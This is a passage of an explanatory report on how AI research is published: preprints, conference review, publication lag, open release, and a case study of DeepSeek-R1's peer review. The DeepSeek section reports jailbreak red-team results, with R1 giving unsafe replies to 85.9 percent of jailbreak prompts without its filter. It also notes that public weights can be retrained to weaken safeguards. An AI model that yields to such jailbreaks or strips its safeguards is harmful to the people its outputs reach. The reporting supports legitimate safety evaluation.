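# Publication lag and open release in AI research: effects on verification and safety knowledge

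## How does an AI research result become public?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) comes mainly from universities and from the companies that build AI systems. Researchers make their findings public by posting papers online, submitting papers to conferences and journals, writing company reports and blog posts, and releasing the programs and models themselves. The same result often appears in more than one of these forms, sometimes months apart.

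Publication spreads a result, certifies it, and can let others test it by giving them what they need to run the experiment themselves. A result is certified when competent people who had no part in the work have judged it sound and worth attention. In most sciences, a journal article both spreads and certifies a result. In AI, results spread mostly through preprints, which are papers that researchers post publicly before, or without, peer review. Certification usually comes later through peer review, in which independent researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Whether others can test the result depends on what else the researchers release, such as their code, data or model.

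Joseph Halpern and David Parkes argued in *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (2011) that computer science as a whole should separate distributing papers from checking them. They wanted every paper to be posted on a public archive, and journals to identify the ones that had passed a careful check. AI researchers adopted the archive but mostly stayed with conferences for the checking.

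In a hypothetical example, four researchers find that a short extra round of training makes a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, much less likely to help with dangerous requests. They finish their paper in the first week of May 2026.

### The preprint

The quickest route is arXiv, a free online repository that began in 1991 for physicists to share papers and now also serves mathematics, computer science and several other fields. It holds nearly 3 million preprints and receives roughly 24,000 submissions a month, according to Physics Today. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, a paper that the team uploads before 2 p.m. US Eastern time on Wednesday 6 May normally becomes public at 8 p.m. that day. A paper uploaded late on a Friday afternoon normally appears on Monday evening.

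Before a submitted paper appears on arXiv, a volunteer moderator with expertise in the subject screens it briefly. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the work, states that moderators "are not referees" and that a typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes. They check whether the paper is in the right subject category, has the form of a scholarly article, and is likely to interest researchers in the field. If the moderator sees no problem, the paper is posted without further action. Moderators can decline a paper for plagiarism or misrepresenting data, but in a minute they can catch only obvious cases. Nobody reruns the experiments or checks the statistics. arXiv has since added rules against low-quality submissions, including a requirement that computer science surveys and position papers first pass peer review elsewhere, as The Decoder reported, and a one-year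 suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. Ordinary research papers still don't need a reviewer's approval.

Once a paper is up it stays on the record, though its authors can post corrected versions.

For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people working in AI and in the study of how people use computers, most of them graduate students or professors, why they post preprints of papers that are going to a conference anyway. The interviewees wanted readers to notice their work among the many other papers, worried that a rival would publish the same idea first, and wanted to advance their careers. Some distrusted peer review. Nine described posting preprints simply as the norm in their field, and one had picked up the practice from an adviser without ever discussing it. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each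 motive is. But conference rules give researchers good reason to fear being second, since a preprint carries a public date. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) doesn't distinguish between preprints and published papers when it decides which earlier work a submission has to be compared with.

About 77 percent of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue, according to an estimate cited by Zhou and colleagues.

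### The conference

The paper goes public on Wednesday 6 May, which is also the deadline for full papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings in the field. So the team submits it there the same day.

Computer scientists often publish at conferences, whereas chemists and historians use conferences for talks and publish in journals. In a 2009 essay for Communications of the ACM, Lance Fortnow traced the difference to the youth of computer science. He argued that the discipline grew up after the Second World War without old publishing habits, when jet travel had made meetings easy to reach, and that it was changing too fast for journals. Fortnow quoted a 1999 memo from the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments. According to the memo, papers took seven months to reach print through a conference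 and one to two years through a journal. Conference papers also received more reviews, four or five compared with two or three. Fixed deadlines help conferences get more reviews in less time, because organisers can recruit reviewers in advance and have them read all the papers in the same few weeks, and the date of the meeting forces a decision.

Fortnow thought the trade-off was no longer worthwhile. The web had made how long a paper took to reach print nearly irrelevant, and in Fortnow's view researchers were submitting papers to meet deadlines, whether or not the work was ready. The AI field still uses these deadlines.

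The imagined paper's summer and autumn follow NeurIPS's published calendar:

- **6 May:** the authors submit the paper.
- **22 July:** they receive the reviews.
- **27 July to 3 August:** authors and reviewers discuss the paper in writing.
- **3 to 10 August:** the reviewers confer without the authors.
- **24 September:** the authors learn the decision.
- **6 December:** the meeting opens in Sydney, with parallel meetings in Atlanta and Paris from the 9th.

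The decision comes about twenty weeks after submission. A result's publication lag is the time between its first public appearance and its peer-reviewed publication. Here the lag is seven months, measured up to the meeting.

Reviewers are volunteers, and many have submitted their own papers to the same conference. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs their reports and recommends a decision. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Preprints make this anonymity harder to maintain. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints under their own names and tells reviewers not to search for them, but Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted to searching online for papers they were assigned.

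Reviewers work mainly from nine pages of text. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload their code, but its handbook tells reviewers that they need not read any supplementary material. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large annual meeting, has a similar rule. In a post on ICLR's submission policies for 2027, its organisers explained that reviewers judge papers separately on correctness and significance. Correctness means that convincing evidence supports the main claims, and the organisers concede that verifying this "can require a huge amount of work". They call significance entirely subjective. Acceptance therefore means that several informed readers found the written evidence persuasive and the finding interesting, even if none of them saw the model refuse a dangerous request.

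The volume of submissions and reviews makes closer checking hard to arrange. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4 percent of the submissions.

Researchers usually resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. NeurIPS sends out its decisions on 24 September, and ICLR's full papers are due on the 25th, with abstracts due the week before. ICLR sends out its decisions on 16 December. A paper that NeurIPS rejects and ICLR accepts has by then been public for more than seven months, and ICLR does not meet until 2027. Sutton and Gong (2017), who studied the use of arXiv in computer science, reported researchers' frustration with this "conference ping-pong". They saw preprints as a way around it because people can read and build on a paper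 while it is still under review.

Outsiders can watch part of the process. ICLR and NeurIPS both run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website that handles submissions, reviews and discussion. OpenReview is a "configurable platform" (*Read more about OpenReview*), so each conference decides how much the public sees. Under ICLR's author guidelines, reviews become public, without the reviewers' names, as soon as the authors receive them, and anyone with an account can comment under their real name. After the decisions, every paper stays online with its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn papers. NeurIPS publishes reviews and discussions only for accepted papers, unless a rejected paper's authors choose within two weeks to make it public.

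Someone who doubts an ICLR paper can therefore read its reviewers' objections and see whether the authors answered them. The reviewers' anonymity can fail, however. During the discussion period for the 2026 conference, a user exploited a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR then received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, with reviewers feeling pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to what they were before the authors' replies and gave every paper a new area chair.

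### Journals and company documents

The team could also send its paper to a journal, either instead of a conference or afterwards in a longer version. An editor picks the reviewers, there is no deadline and often no strict page limit, and the reviewers can ask for several rounds of changes. Halpern and Parkes noted that conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers. The drawback is time, although the process does not always take the one to two years given in the 1999 memo. *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*, a journal for database research, was already guaranteeing reviews within two months in 2011.

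Suppose that one of the four works for a company that develops language models. The company may prefer to announce the finding itself, in a blog post or a technical report. Colleagues and managers, and perhaps lawyers, will probably read the draft, but no outsider has to approve it, and the company picks the date. Many technical reports, such as Alibaba's on its Qwen3 models, also go on arXiv, where they look like any other preprint.

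If the company uses the new training method in a product, the result may also appear in a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. This is often the most detailed document available on how a particular commercial model behaves. It may include some findings from outside testers whom the company invited to try the model before launch. The company writes the card, however, and usually publishes it at launch rather than on a reviewer's schedule.

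### What "open" means

AI researchers had to fight for the free access to papers that they now take for granted. In October 2001 forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a Kluwer journal, announced their resignation in a letter that Jordan (2001), in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, sent to colleagues. They wrote that papers now travelled easily over the internet, but the journal's were available only by subscription, which cost institutions $1,050 a year according to the copy of the letter that Stevan Harnad reposted. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a free online journal that Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT had founded in spring 2000, as Gavaghan recounted in *The future's bright, the future's online*. The rise of arXiv then made free reading routine. Sutton and Gong found that the share of papers from 63 selective computer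 science conferences that were on arXiv rose from 1 percent to 23 percent in the ten years to 2017, and that it was above 60 percent in machine learning. When Springer Nature announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, about 3,000 people had pledged by mid-May 2018 not to submit to, review for or edit it, according to the *Science* report that Price (2018) excerpted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*. Their statement, which Boing Boing reprinted in *Thousands of prominent AI researchers tell Nature they won't have anything to* (2018), rejected journals that charge authors as well as those that charge readers. The new journal replied that it could coexist with the free outlets, as The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* reported, and it went ahead.

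Those campaigns were about being able to read research. In AI, "open" can also refer to code, a model's weights, or everything that went into making the model. Which of these is released matters a good deal to anyone who wants to check a claim.

If only the paper is public, a sceptic can follow the researchers' argument and look for numbers that don't add up. To test the claim, the sceptic has to rebuild the experiment from the paper's description and guess at whatever it leaves out.

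**Runnable code** removes much of the guesswork. NeurIPS asks that submitted code include the training and evaluation programs and a list of the other software they need. A second team can then see exactly how the first team counted a refusal, but it may still lack the data or the computing power to train anything.

**Downloadable weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whether or not its data and training code are public. Here, outsiders could send the model thousands of dangerous requests and count the refusals. They could not easily establish why it refuses, since the cause might be the extra round of training or something in the earlier training data.

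A **fully open model** comes with its weights, training data and training code. A second team with enough computing power could then train the model with and without the extra round and compare the two versions. At the other extreme, outsiders can use a **closed model** only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). They can send it requests and read the replies for as long as the developer keeps that version running.

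Companies often describe a model as "open" when they have released only the weights. Developers can put research materials such as weights online in an afternoon, without peer review. Any checking is left to the people who download them.

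## How far does peer-reviewed publication lag behind preprints and new models?

The imagined NeurIPS paper had a publication lag of seven months, but it was accepted on its first submission, and many papers aren't. Studies of particular AI systems face a further delay, because the developer may replace the system while the researchers are still working. Model age at publication measures this delay as the time from the release of the newest model a study tests until the study appears.

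### From preprint to conference

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *TopVenues*, measured publication lag in computer security, a field that, like AI, relies on selective annual conferences. They searched arXiv's security category for preprints of 2,537 papers from the four top-ranked security conferences of 2024 and 2025, and found matches with a similar title and at least one shared author for 742 of them (29.2 percent). The median preprint appeared 154 days, or about five months, before the start of the month in which the conference met. A quarter appeared less than 47 days before, and a tenth more than 442 days before.

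The 154-day lag ends at the conference, weeks or months after authors learn the decision. The sample also includes only accepted papers, so it leaves out preprints that every conference rejected. The longest lags may belong to papers that other conferences had rejected first, but Barbieri and colleagues did not trace earlier submissions.

*The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open publishing, cites a median of about five and a half months between preprint and journal publication for papers on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. It cites an average of 16.3 months for three branches of mathematics. The security conferences were therefore hardly quicker than biology journals, even though speed was one of the main arguments for conferences. The comparison is loose because the lag depends on when researchers in each field choose to post their preprints.

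### Papers that never get in

*How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 77 percent of computer science preprints reach a peer-reviewed venue. The researchers looked up 141,961 papers posted to arXiv between 2008 and 2017 and found that about 66 percent had been published under the same title. They then trained a language model to recognise likely matches among papers whose titles had changed, which added another 11 percent. Nearly a quarter of the papers had apparently never passed peer review. The median unpublished paper had one citation, compared with ten for the published ones.

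The 77 percent figure is probably too high for AI preprints today. Lin and colleagues included papers that were uploaded to arXiv after publication, which were certain to count as published. The published share also fell over the decade, while the yearly number of preprints grew more than fivefold. Some of that fall may have occurred because the newest papers had had only about two years to get through review when the team collected its data in 2019.

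Timing distorts recent counts even more. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) matched preprints from 2023 to 2025 with journal articles and found that 47 percent of the biology preprints and 41 percent of the medicine preprints had already been published. The same problem affects the 43.5 percent that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) gives for preprints cited to AI regulators. Many of the unpublished papers were still under review. A better method is to follow preprints from the day they are posted and include those still unpublished in the calculation. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* did this for research in general. One year after posting, 32.2 percent of preprints from 2019 had passed peer review, compared with 22.6 percent of preprints from 2020 to 2022 that were not about COVID-19.

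In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them. The largest group, 72 papers, had gone to AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline fell six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. Another 15 were accepted at a later NeurIPS. The search relied on similar titles, so some of the 584 papers it didn't find may have come out under new titles.

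ICLR's public archive makes the abandoned papers easier to see. For *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) looked up 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers that also covers arXiv. About 23 percent had no match, and most of these were rejected papers that never appeared on arXiv. Anyone can read them on OpenReview, but a researcher who searches the usual databases will probably miss them.

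### What a rejection costs

Suppose NeurIPS rejects the four researchers' paper and they keep submitting it until a conference accepts it. Assume every conference accepts 27.4 percent of submissions, ICLR's rate in 2026, and each round takes four months. Four months is between the roughly twenty weeks NeurIPS takes to reach a decision and the just under twelve weeks ICLR takes for its 2027 conference. After a decision, authors may also have to wait for another deadline.

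If the chance of acceptance is the same in every round, the average number of rounds is one divided by that chance:

1 / 0.274 ≈ 3.65 rounds

At four months each, the average wait is 14.6 months, or about 15. The chance of being rejected in any one round is 72.6 percent, so the chance of being rejected three times in a row is:

0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 ≈ 0.38

After one year, 38 percent of such papers would still not have been accepted, and after two years, about 15 percent.

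Papers differ in their chances of acceptance. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated ICLR 2027 from its public review scores, with 32 percent of papers accepted. They defined a paper's quality as what its reviewers' judgments have in common. A paper in the top tenth by quality was accepted three times out of four, and one at the cutoff four times out of ten. If each round takes four months and rejected papers are resubmitted until accepted, the average wait would be a little over five months for the first paper, ten months for the second, and more than three years for a weak paper with a one-in-ten chance.

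Because of this spread, the simple calculation underestimates how many papers are still waiting after several rounds. If half of all papers have a 45 percent chance of acceptance in each round and the other half have a 10 percent chance, the average chance at the start is still about 27 percent. But most of the stronger half is soon accepted, leaving mainly papers with low odds. After three rounds, about 45 percent of all papers are still waiting, compared with 38 percent when every paper has the same odds.

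The rounds of review are also not independent. A serious flaw that one set of reviewers notices will often concern the next set too, and authors who fix it improve their chances. For a paper near the cutoff, the outcome depends a good deal on which reviewers it gets. *Position* (2025), which calls on conferences to publish refutations, cites a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that then won a best paper award at ICLR 2025. The winning paper's senior author said its key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions.

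Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew a quarter of the papers that ICLR had reviewed in 2025. They withdrew 56 percent of the lowest-scoring tenth but almost none of the highest-scoring tenth. The 27.4 percent acceptance rate for 2026 counts withdrawn papers as not accepted. Among papers that stayed in until the decision, ICLR accepted 39 percent. At that rate, the average wait drops to about ten months, and 23 percent of papers remain unaccepted after three rounds. The 15-month figure is therefore a rough estimate of the delay from repeated rejection, and an individual paper can wait much less or much longer.

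### Why researchers don't wait

Of the 15 people Zhou and colleagues interviewed about preprints, seven complained about how long review takes and eleven about its quality or strictness. One associate professor's paper spent two years in review, including a round of minor revisions, before the venue rejected it. An assistant professor waited almost two years for an accepted article to appear online, which she considered unacceptable for someone looking for a job.

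Researchers can compete closely for credit. One doctoral student remembered two very similar papers that reached arXiv two days apart, and another expected that waiting for acceptance could take a year or more. Preprints also let employers read junior job seekers' work while it is still under review.

Ten of the interviewees worried about the lack of quality control on preprint servers, and two had never posted a preprint.

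Some interviewees used to wait for acceptance before posting a preprint but now post around the time they submit, partly because conferences have relaxed their rules. Because publication lag is measured from the posting date, this change lengthens it even if reviewers work as fast as before. A growing lag can therefore mean that readers are getting results earlier.

### How old the tested models are

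In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that tested general-purpose language models and appeared between 2023 and 28 November 2026: 1,622 journal articles, 143 preprints, 77 conference papers and 3 book chapters. The table gives the median number of days between the release of the tested model and the publication's first appearance online. When a publication tested several models, Gabashvili used the most recent one, so the others were often older still. The last column covers all formats, but only publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor model.

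| Year | Journal articles | Preprints | Appeared after the successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 261 days | 142 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 504 days | 226 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 564 days | 307 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 569 days | 228 days | 97.0% |
| All years | 504.5 days | 218 days | 91.1% |

The typical journal article tested a model more than 16 months old, and the typical preprint tested one about seven months old. The median lag for conference papers was 509 days, no shorter than for journals, but there were few conference papers, and Gabashvili sometimes had to use the conference date in place of the publication date.

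The low figures for 2023 are little evidence of how fast researchers worked that year, because a model released in late 2022 could not be very old in 2023. Between 2025 and 2026, the median age across all formats fell slightly, from 557 to 531 days, but the share of publications that a successor model had overtaken rose to 97 percent. If developers release models more often, a study can be more likely to come out after a successor even if it takes no longer than before.

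Gabashvili counted a model as a successor if it came later in the same developer's line. A successor isn't necessarily better at the task in the study. Its release doesn't make the older result wrong, but readers no longer have a good reason to assume that the current model behaves the same way.

### Where the time goes

To find out how much of the delay comes from journals, Gabashvili split each article's model age into two parts:

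model age at publication = model age at submission + time from submission to publication

For the 545 articles with usable dates, the median age at submission (the day the journal received the manuscript) was 299 days, and the median time from submission to publication was 137 days. The period before submission was the longer of the two in 77.4 percent of these articles. The two medians don't add up to the 504.5 days in the table because most journal articles gave no submission date, and because the medians of two parts need not add up to the median of the whole.

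Suppose a hospital team tests a model released on 1 January 2025. At these median times, the journal would receive the team's manuscript on 27 October and publish the article on 13 March 2026. If the developer released a successor in August, the study would already be out of date when the team submitted it, before the journal could do anything about the delay.

Gabashvili could identify a successor model for 538 of the articles with usable dates, and 494 of those articles came out after the successor's release. For 398 of the 494 (80.6 percent), the successor was already available when the journal received the manuscript. The other 96 were overtaken while the journal was handling them. If every journal had published every article on the day it arrived, 74 percent of the 538 would still have appeared after the successor's release, compared with the actual 92 percent, so faster review would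 help but leave most of the gap.

Articles with the oldest models also fell behind mostly before submission. Gabashvili compared, year by year, the quarter of articles with the oldest models to the quarter with the newest. At publication, the models in the first group were on average 719 days older, and 606 of those days had built up before submission.

The reasons for the delay before submission are less clear. Researchers may start with a model that is already old, wait for ethical approval, run the tests and spend months writing. Gabashvili found no clear sign that studies with human judges or more complicated designs were submitted later than others. The evidence on human judges is weak, because Gabashvili could identify who or what did the judging in only 278 of 688 cases.

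Some of the time before submission may be peer review at other journals. If two journals reject an article, the model it studies is much older by the time a third receives it, and the whole delay counts as age at submission. The dates don't show how often this happened. The 80.6 percent figure therefore means that a single journal can gain little by working faster, but it may understate what the field would gain if every journal did.

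Preprints seem to start from newer models than journal articles do. The median model in a preprint was 218 days old at posting, compared with 299 days at submission for journal articles. After adjusting for the year and for how the publications were found, Gabashvili estimated an average difference of 109 days (95 percent confidence interval, 66 to 152). The difference between formats was not significant in a fuller analysis that also accounted for which model each study had tested. Gabashvili also compared different studies, rather than preprints with their own later journal versions, so the 109 days do not measure how much time a team saves by posting its paper.

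The sample is also a poor guide to machine learning research. About 77 percent of the publications concern health, where a study may need clinicians' time and an ethics board's permission. Only about a third of the journal articles had a submission date. Gabashvili found nearly all the publications from 2023 and 2024 in existing literature reviews but nearly all those from 2026 by searching databases, so the trend over the years is less certain than the large gap between releases and journal articles.

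Gabashvili cites a *Journal of Endourology* study by Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) that analysed 5,343 medical publications on generative AI. At publication, the newest model in each paper had a median age of 14.2 months, and newer releases were available for 94 percent of the papers. The health-related part of Gabashvili's own sample had the same median, although the two studies chose their publications differently.

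### How quickly researchers move on

The effect of a 14- or 16-month delay depends on how long a model stays in use. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined 108,514 papers that cite any of 62 language models. An automated classifier separated the roughly 22,500 papers that had used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one. Trišović then measured how long each model took to reach its peak year of use and its lifespan, which the paper defines as how long its use stayed above half of that peak.

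Use of a typical model rises after release, peaks and then declines. The peak came 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, 2.0 years for those from 2022 and 1.5 years for those from 2023. On average, each later year of release was associated with a 27 percent shorter time to the peak and a 23 percent shorter lifespan. At that pace, a model's lifespan is less than half that of a model released three years earlier. A journal that still takes 137 days to publish an article therefore takes up a growing share of the period in which researchers care about the model.

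Trišović could only include models whose use had peaked by the end of 2025. A 2023 model whose use was still growing would be missing, which makes recent models look more short-lived than they are. The trend weakened only modestly when Trišović restricted the analysis to models with a longer record, so the missing models probably explain a small part of it.

These peaks also include publication lag, because Trišović dated a model's use by the year a paper came out, not when the experiments were run. By the time published use of a model peaks, some of those researchers will already have moved to its successor. The median journal article in Gabashvili's sample came out when its newest model was 1.4 years old, close to the 1.5-year peak for models released in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different fields, but it suggests that many journal evaluations come out just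 as research on the model is about to decline.

Gabashvili proposes that researchers release their test results, code and model versions before formal review is complete, and state the date they last ran the tests. Readers could then distinguish a team that deliberately chose an older model from one whose results had waited a year to be published. Gabashvili did not test the proposal, and it would not shorten the time before the experiments.

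## What does peer review add, and what does it miss?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and described its training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. Eight months later, on 17 September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), along with the referees' comments. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Because both versions are public, outsiders can see what peer review changed.

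### What the referees got out of DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, purely by trial and error. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program gave an attempt 1 point if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, each attempt then received a score relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

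If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example solutions that people had edited or checked, and further rounds of training.

The January preprint already explained this method. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek responded to the referees by adding technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety, and by toning down language that made the model sound human. Much of the new material is in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. The supplement lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems for the trial-and-error training, and breaks down about 800,000 examples from a later stage by subject and average length.

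The supplement gives the cost of training R1 for the first time, although Scientific American doesn't mention a referee asking for it. DeepSeek ran 512 processors for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and used another 5,000 processor-hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour. This leaves out the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the supplement's cost table has no entry for earlier experiments with a smaller model. Readers can now check the arithmetic and see what the total excludes, but they still have to rely on DeepSeek's own count of the hours.

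The safety report is probably the most useful addition. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the replies. It then combined the questions with 2,232 templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with the filter it uses in its own app. The filter checks a user's question for risky keywords and, if it finds any, uses another model to determine whether to withdraw the reply.

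| Model | Unsafe replies to direct questions | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The figures for the closed models include whatever filters their developers apply. Someone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without DeepSeek's filter, so the 85.9 percent figure applies to them unless they build their own, as DeepSeek recommends.

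In the main text, Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions and for a test in 50 languages in which the two models had nearly equal safety scores. Under jailbreaks, however, R1 gave almost three times as many unsafe replies. Guo and colleagues do warn in the main text that jailbreaks can draw out dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

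The referees had less success with the language. The January abstract credited R1-Zero with "numerous powerful and intriguing reasoning behaviors". The *Nature* version still describes the model's "aha moment", in which it interrupts its own solution with "Wait, wait", and still refers to the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning, the technical name for this kind of trial and error. The corrective appears only in the supplement, where DeepSeek explains that it trained R1 to reason in the first person partly because users find that more engaging, and concedes that this may win unwarranted trust. DeepSeek adds that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects its own engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

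One headline result also changed between the versions. In January, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero solved 71.0 percent of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition on a single try. The *Nature* paper gives 77.9 percent. DeepSeek later put most of the reviewed text into the preprint, so the current arXiv version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) differs considerably from the January version. Two papers that cite "the preprint" may be citing different results.

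### What the referees could not check

When R1 came out, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that the base model was trained on data from the web, including pages with many answers written by OpenAI models. The referees could not search that data, because DeepSeek released only samples of what it used to train R1.

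Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's denial of using copied examples was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, could not be completely sure. He found other laboratories' replication attempts more persuasive, because they suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without copied examples.

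As its own evidence, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The small model could not have been trained on that model's reasoning, yet its score on the 2024 competition rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. The method can therefore work without copied reasoning, but the experiment can't show what R1's own base model had learned from the web.

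The test scores raise a similar problem, since a model that has seen the questions during training may have memorised the answers. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admits that this filter misses rephrased questions. A better check is to use questions written after the model was trained. R1 solved 75 percent of the questions on a 2025 edition of the same competition, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its mathematical ability, though it could still have raised scores on the older benchmarks.

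Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and another referee, doubted that R1's written reasoning shows how it reaches an answer. He pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that training rewards everything in a successful attempt, including detours and dead ends. The scoring formula supports this, because each attempt gets a single score based on its final answer. The text may help the model reach that answer without accurately recording how it got there. Kambhampati still welcomed the process because DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" and others could now test and improve the method.

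Some problems in the supplement survived review. Its summary of the safety results praises R1's handling of questions about illegal behaviour, but 6.6 percent of those replies were unsafe with the filter and 28.9 percent without it. The unfiltered rate was the highest of any model in that comparison. In a smaller slip, the table of training data lists 17,000 coding problems, including bug fixes, while the text describes 17,000 contest problems plus 8,000 bug fixes. Neither slip affects the paper's conclusions, but *Nature* printed the supplement unedited, and the referees may not have read every line closely.

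In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher in AI governance describes a published commentary on the R1 study and objects that DeepSeek gave the number of training problems without documenting where they came from, how it collected them, or whether they raised bias or copyright concerns. This is somewhat overstated, because the supplement names some sources, including 5,151 problems from the programming website Codeforces. But it describes most of the data only in general terms, such as textbooks and online repositories.

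The critic also calls the safety tests static. DeepSeek tested jailbreaks, but with a fixed set of templates. A real attacker can look at a refusal and try something else, so even the 85.9 percent could be too low. The critic's other complaint is that the paper never discusses who is responsible when R1 produces harmful content, but referees of a technical paper may not have seen that question as theirs.

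### What had happened by September

By the time the reviewed paper appeared, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model on Hugging Face. Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. The *Nature* supplement cites follow-up studies that DeepSeek's work had inspired.

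Nobody who built on R1 in those eight months had the safety report. Parts of it didn't exist when the weights came out, since DeepSeek took some of the comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after the release. Outsiders could run safety tests on the weights themselves, and some did, but the referees could not influence whether or how DeepSeek released the model.

### Would another committee have agreed?

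For most AI papers, the only part of peer review that readers notice is whether the paper was accepted. NeurIPS has twice measured how much that decision depends on who reviews the paper. Both experiments took place before chatbots were widely used.

In 2014 the programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of these 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

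Some of the agreement would have occurred by chance. Each committee accepted about 26 percent of the papers. If both had drawn lots at that rate, one would have accepted a paper and the other rejected it in this share of cases:

2 × 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.38

Accepting papers at random would have produced a disagreement rate of 38 percent. The committees' actual rate was 26 percent, so their judgment removed about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

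Alina Beygelzimer and the other programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment with 882 papers, again about a tenth of the submissions. The two committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, whereas random decisions at that year's acceptance rate would have produced about 35 percent disagreement. As in 2014, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, and the same was true of "spotlights", the papers a committee rated as especially good. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the consistency of its decisions had not clearly changed.

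Two careful reviewers can agree that a result is correct but differ on whether it is interesting enough for the conference, so disagreement isn't always a mistake. Years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' citations. They found no relationship among the accepted papers and some relationship among the rejected ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations measure attention, and a flawed paper can be cited often.

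The experiments also can't show how often reviewers catch false results, because that would require knowing which papers were wrong. If both committees accept a paper with a hidden error, their decisions count as agreement.

### Reviews written by machines

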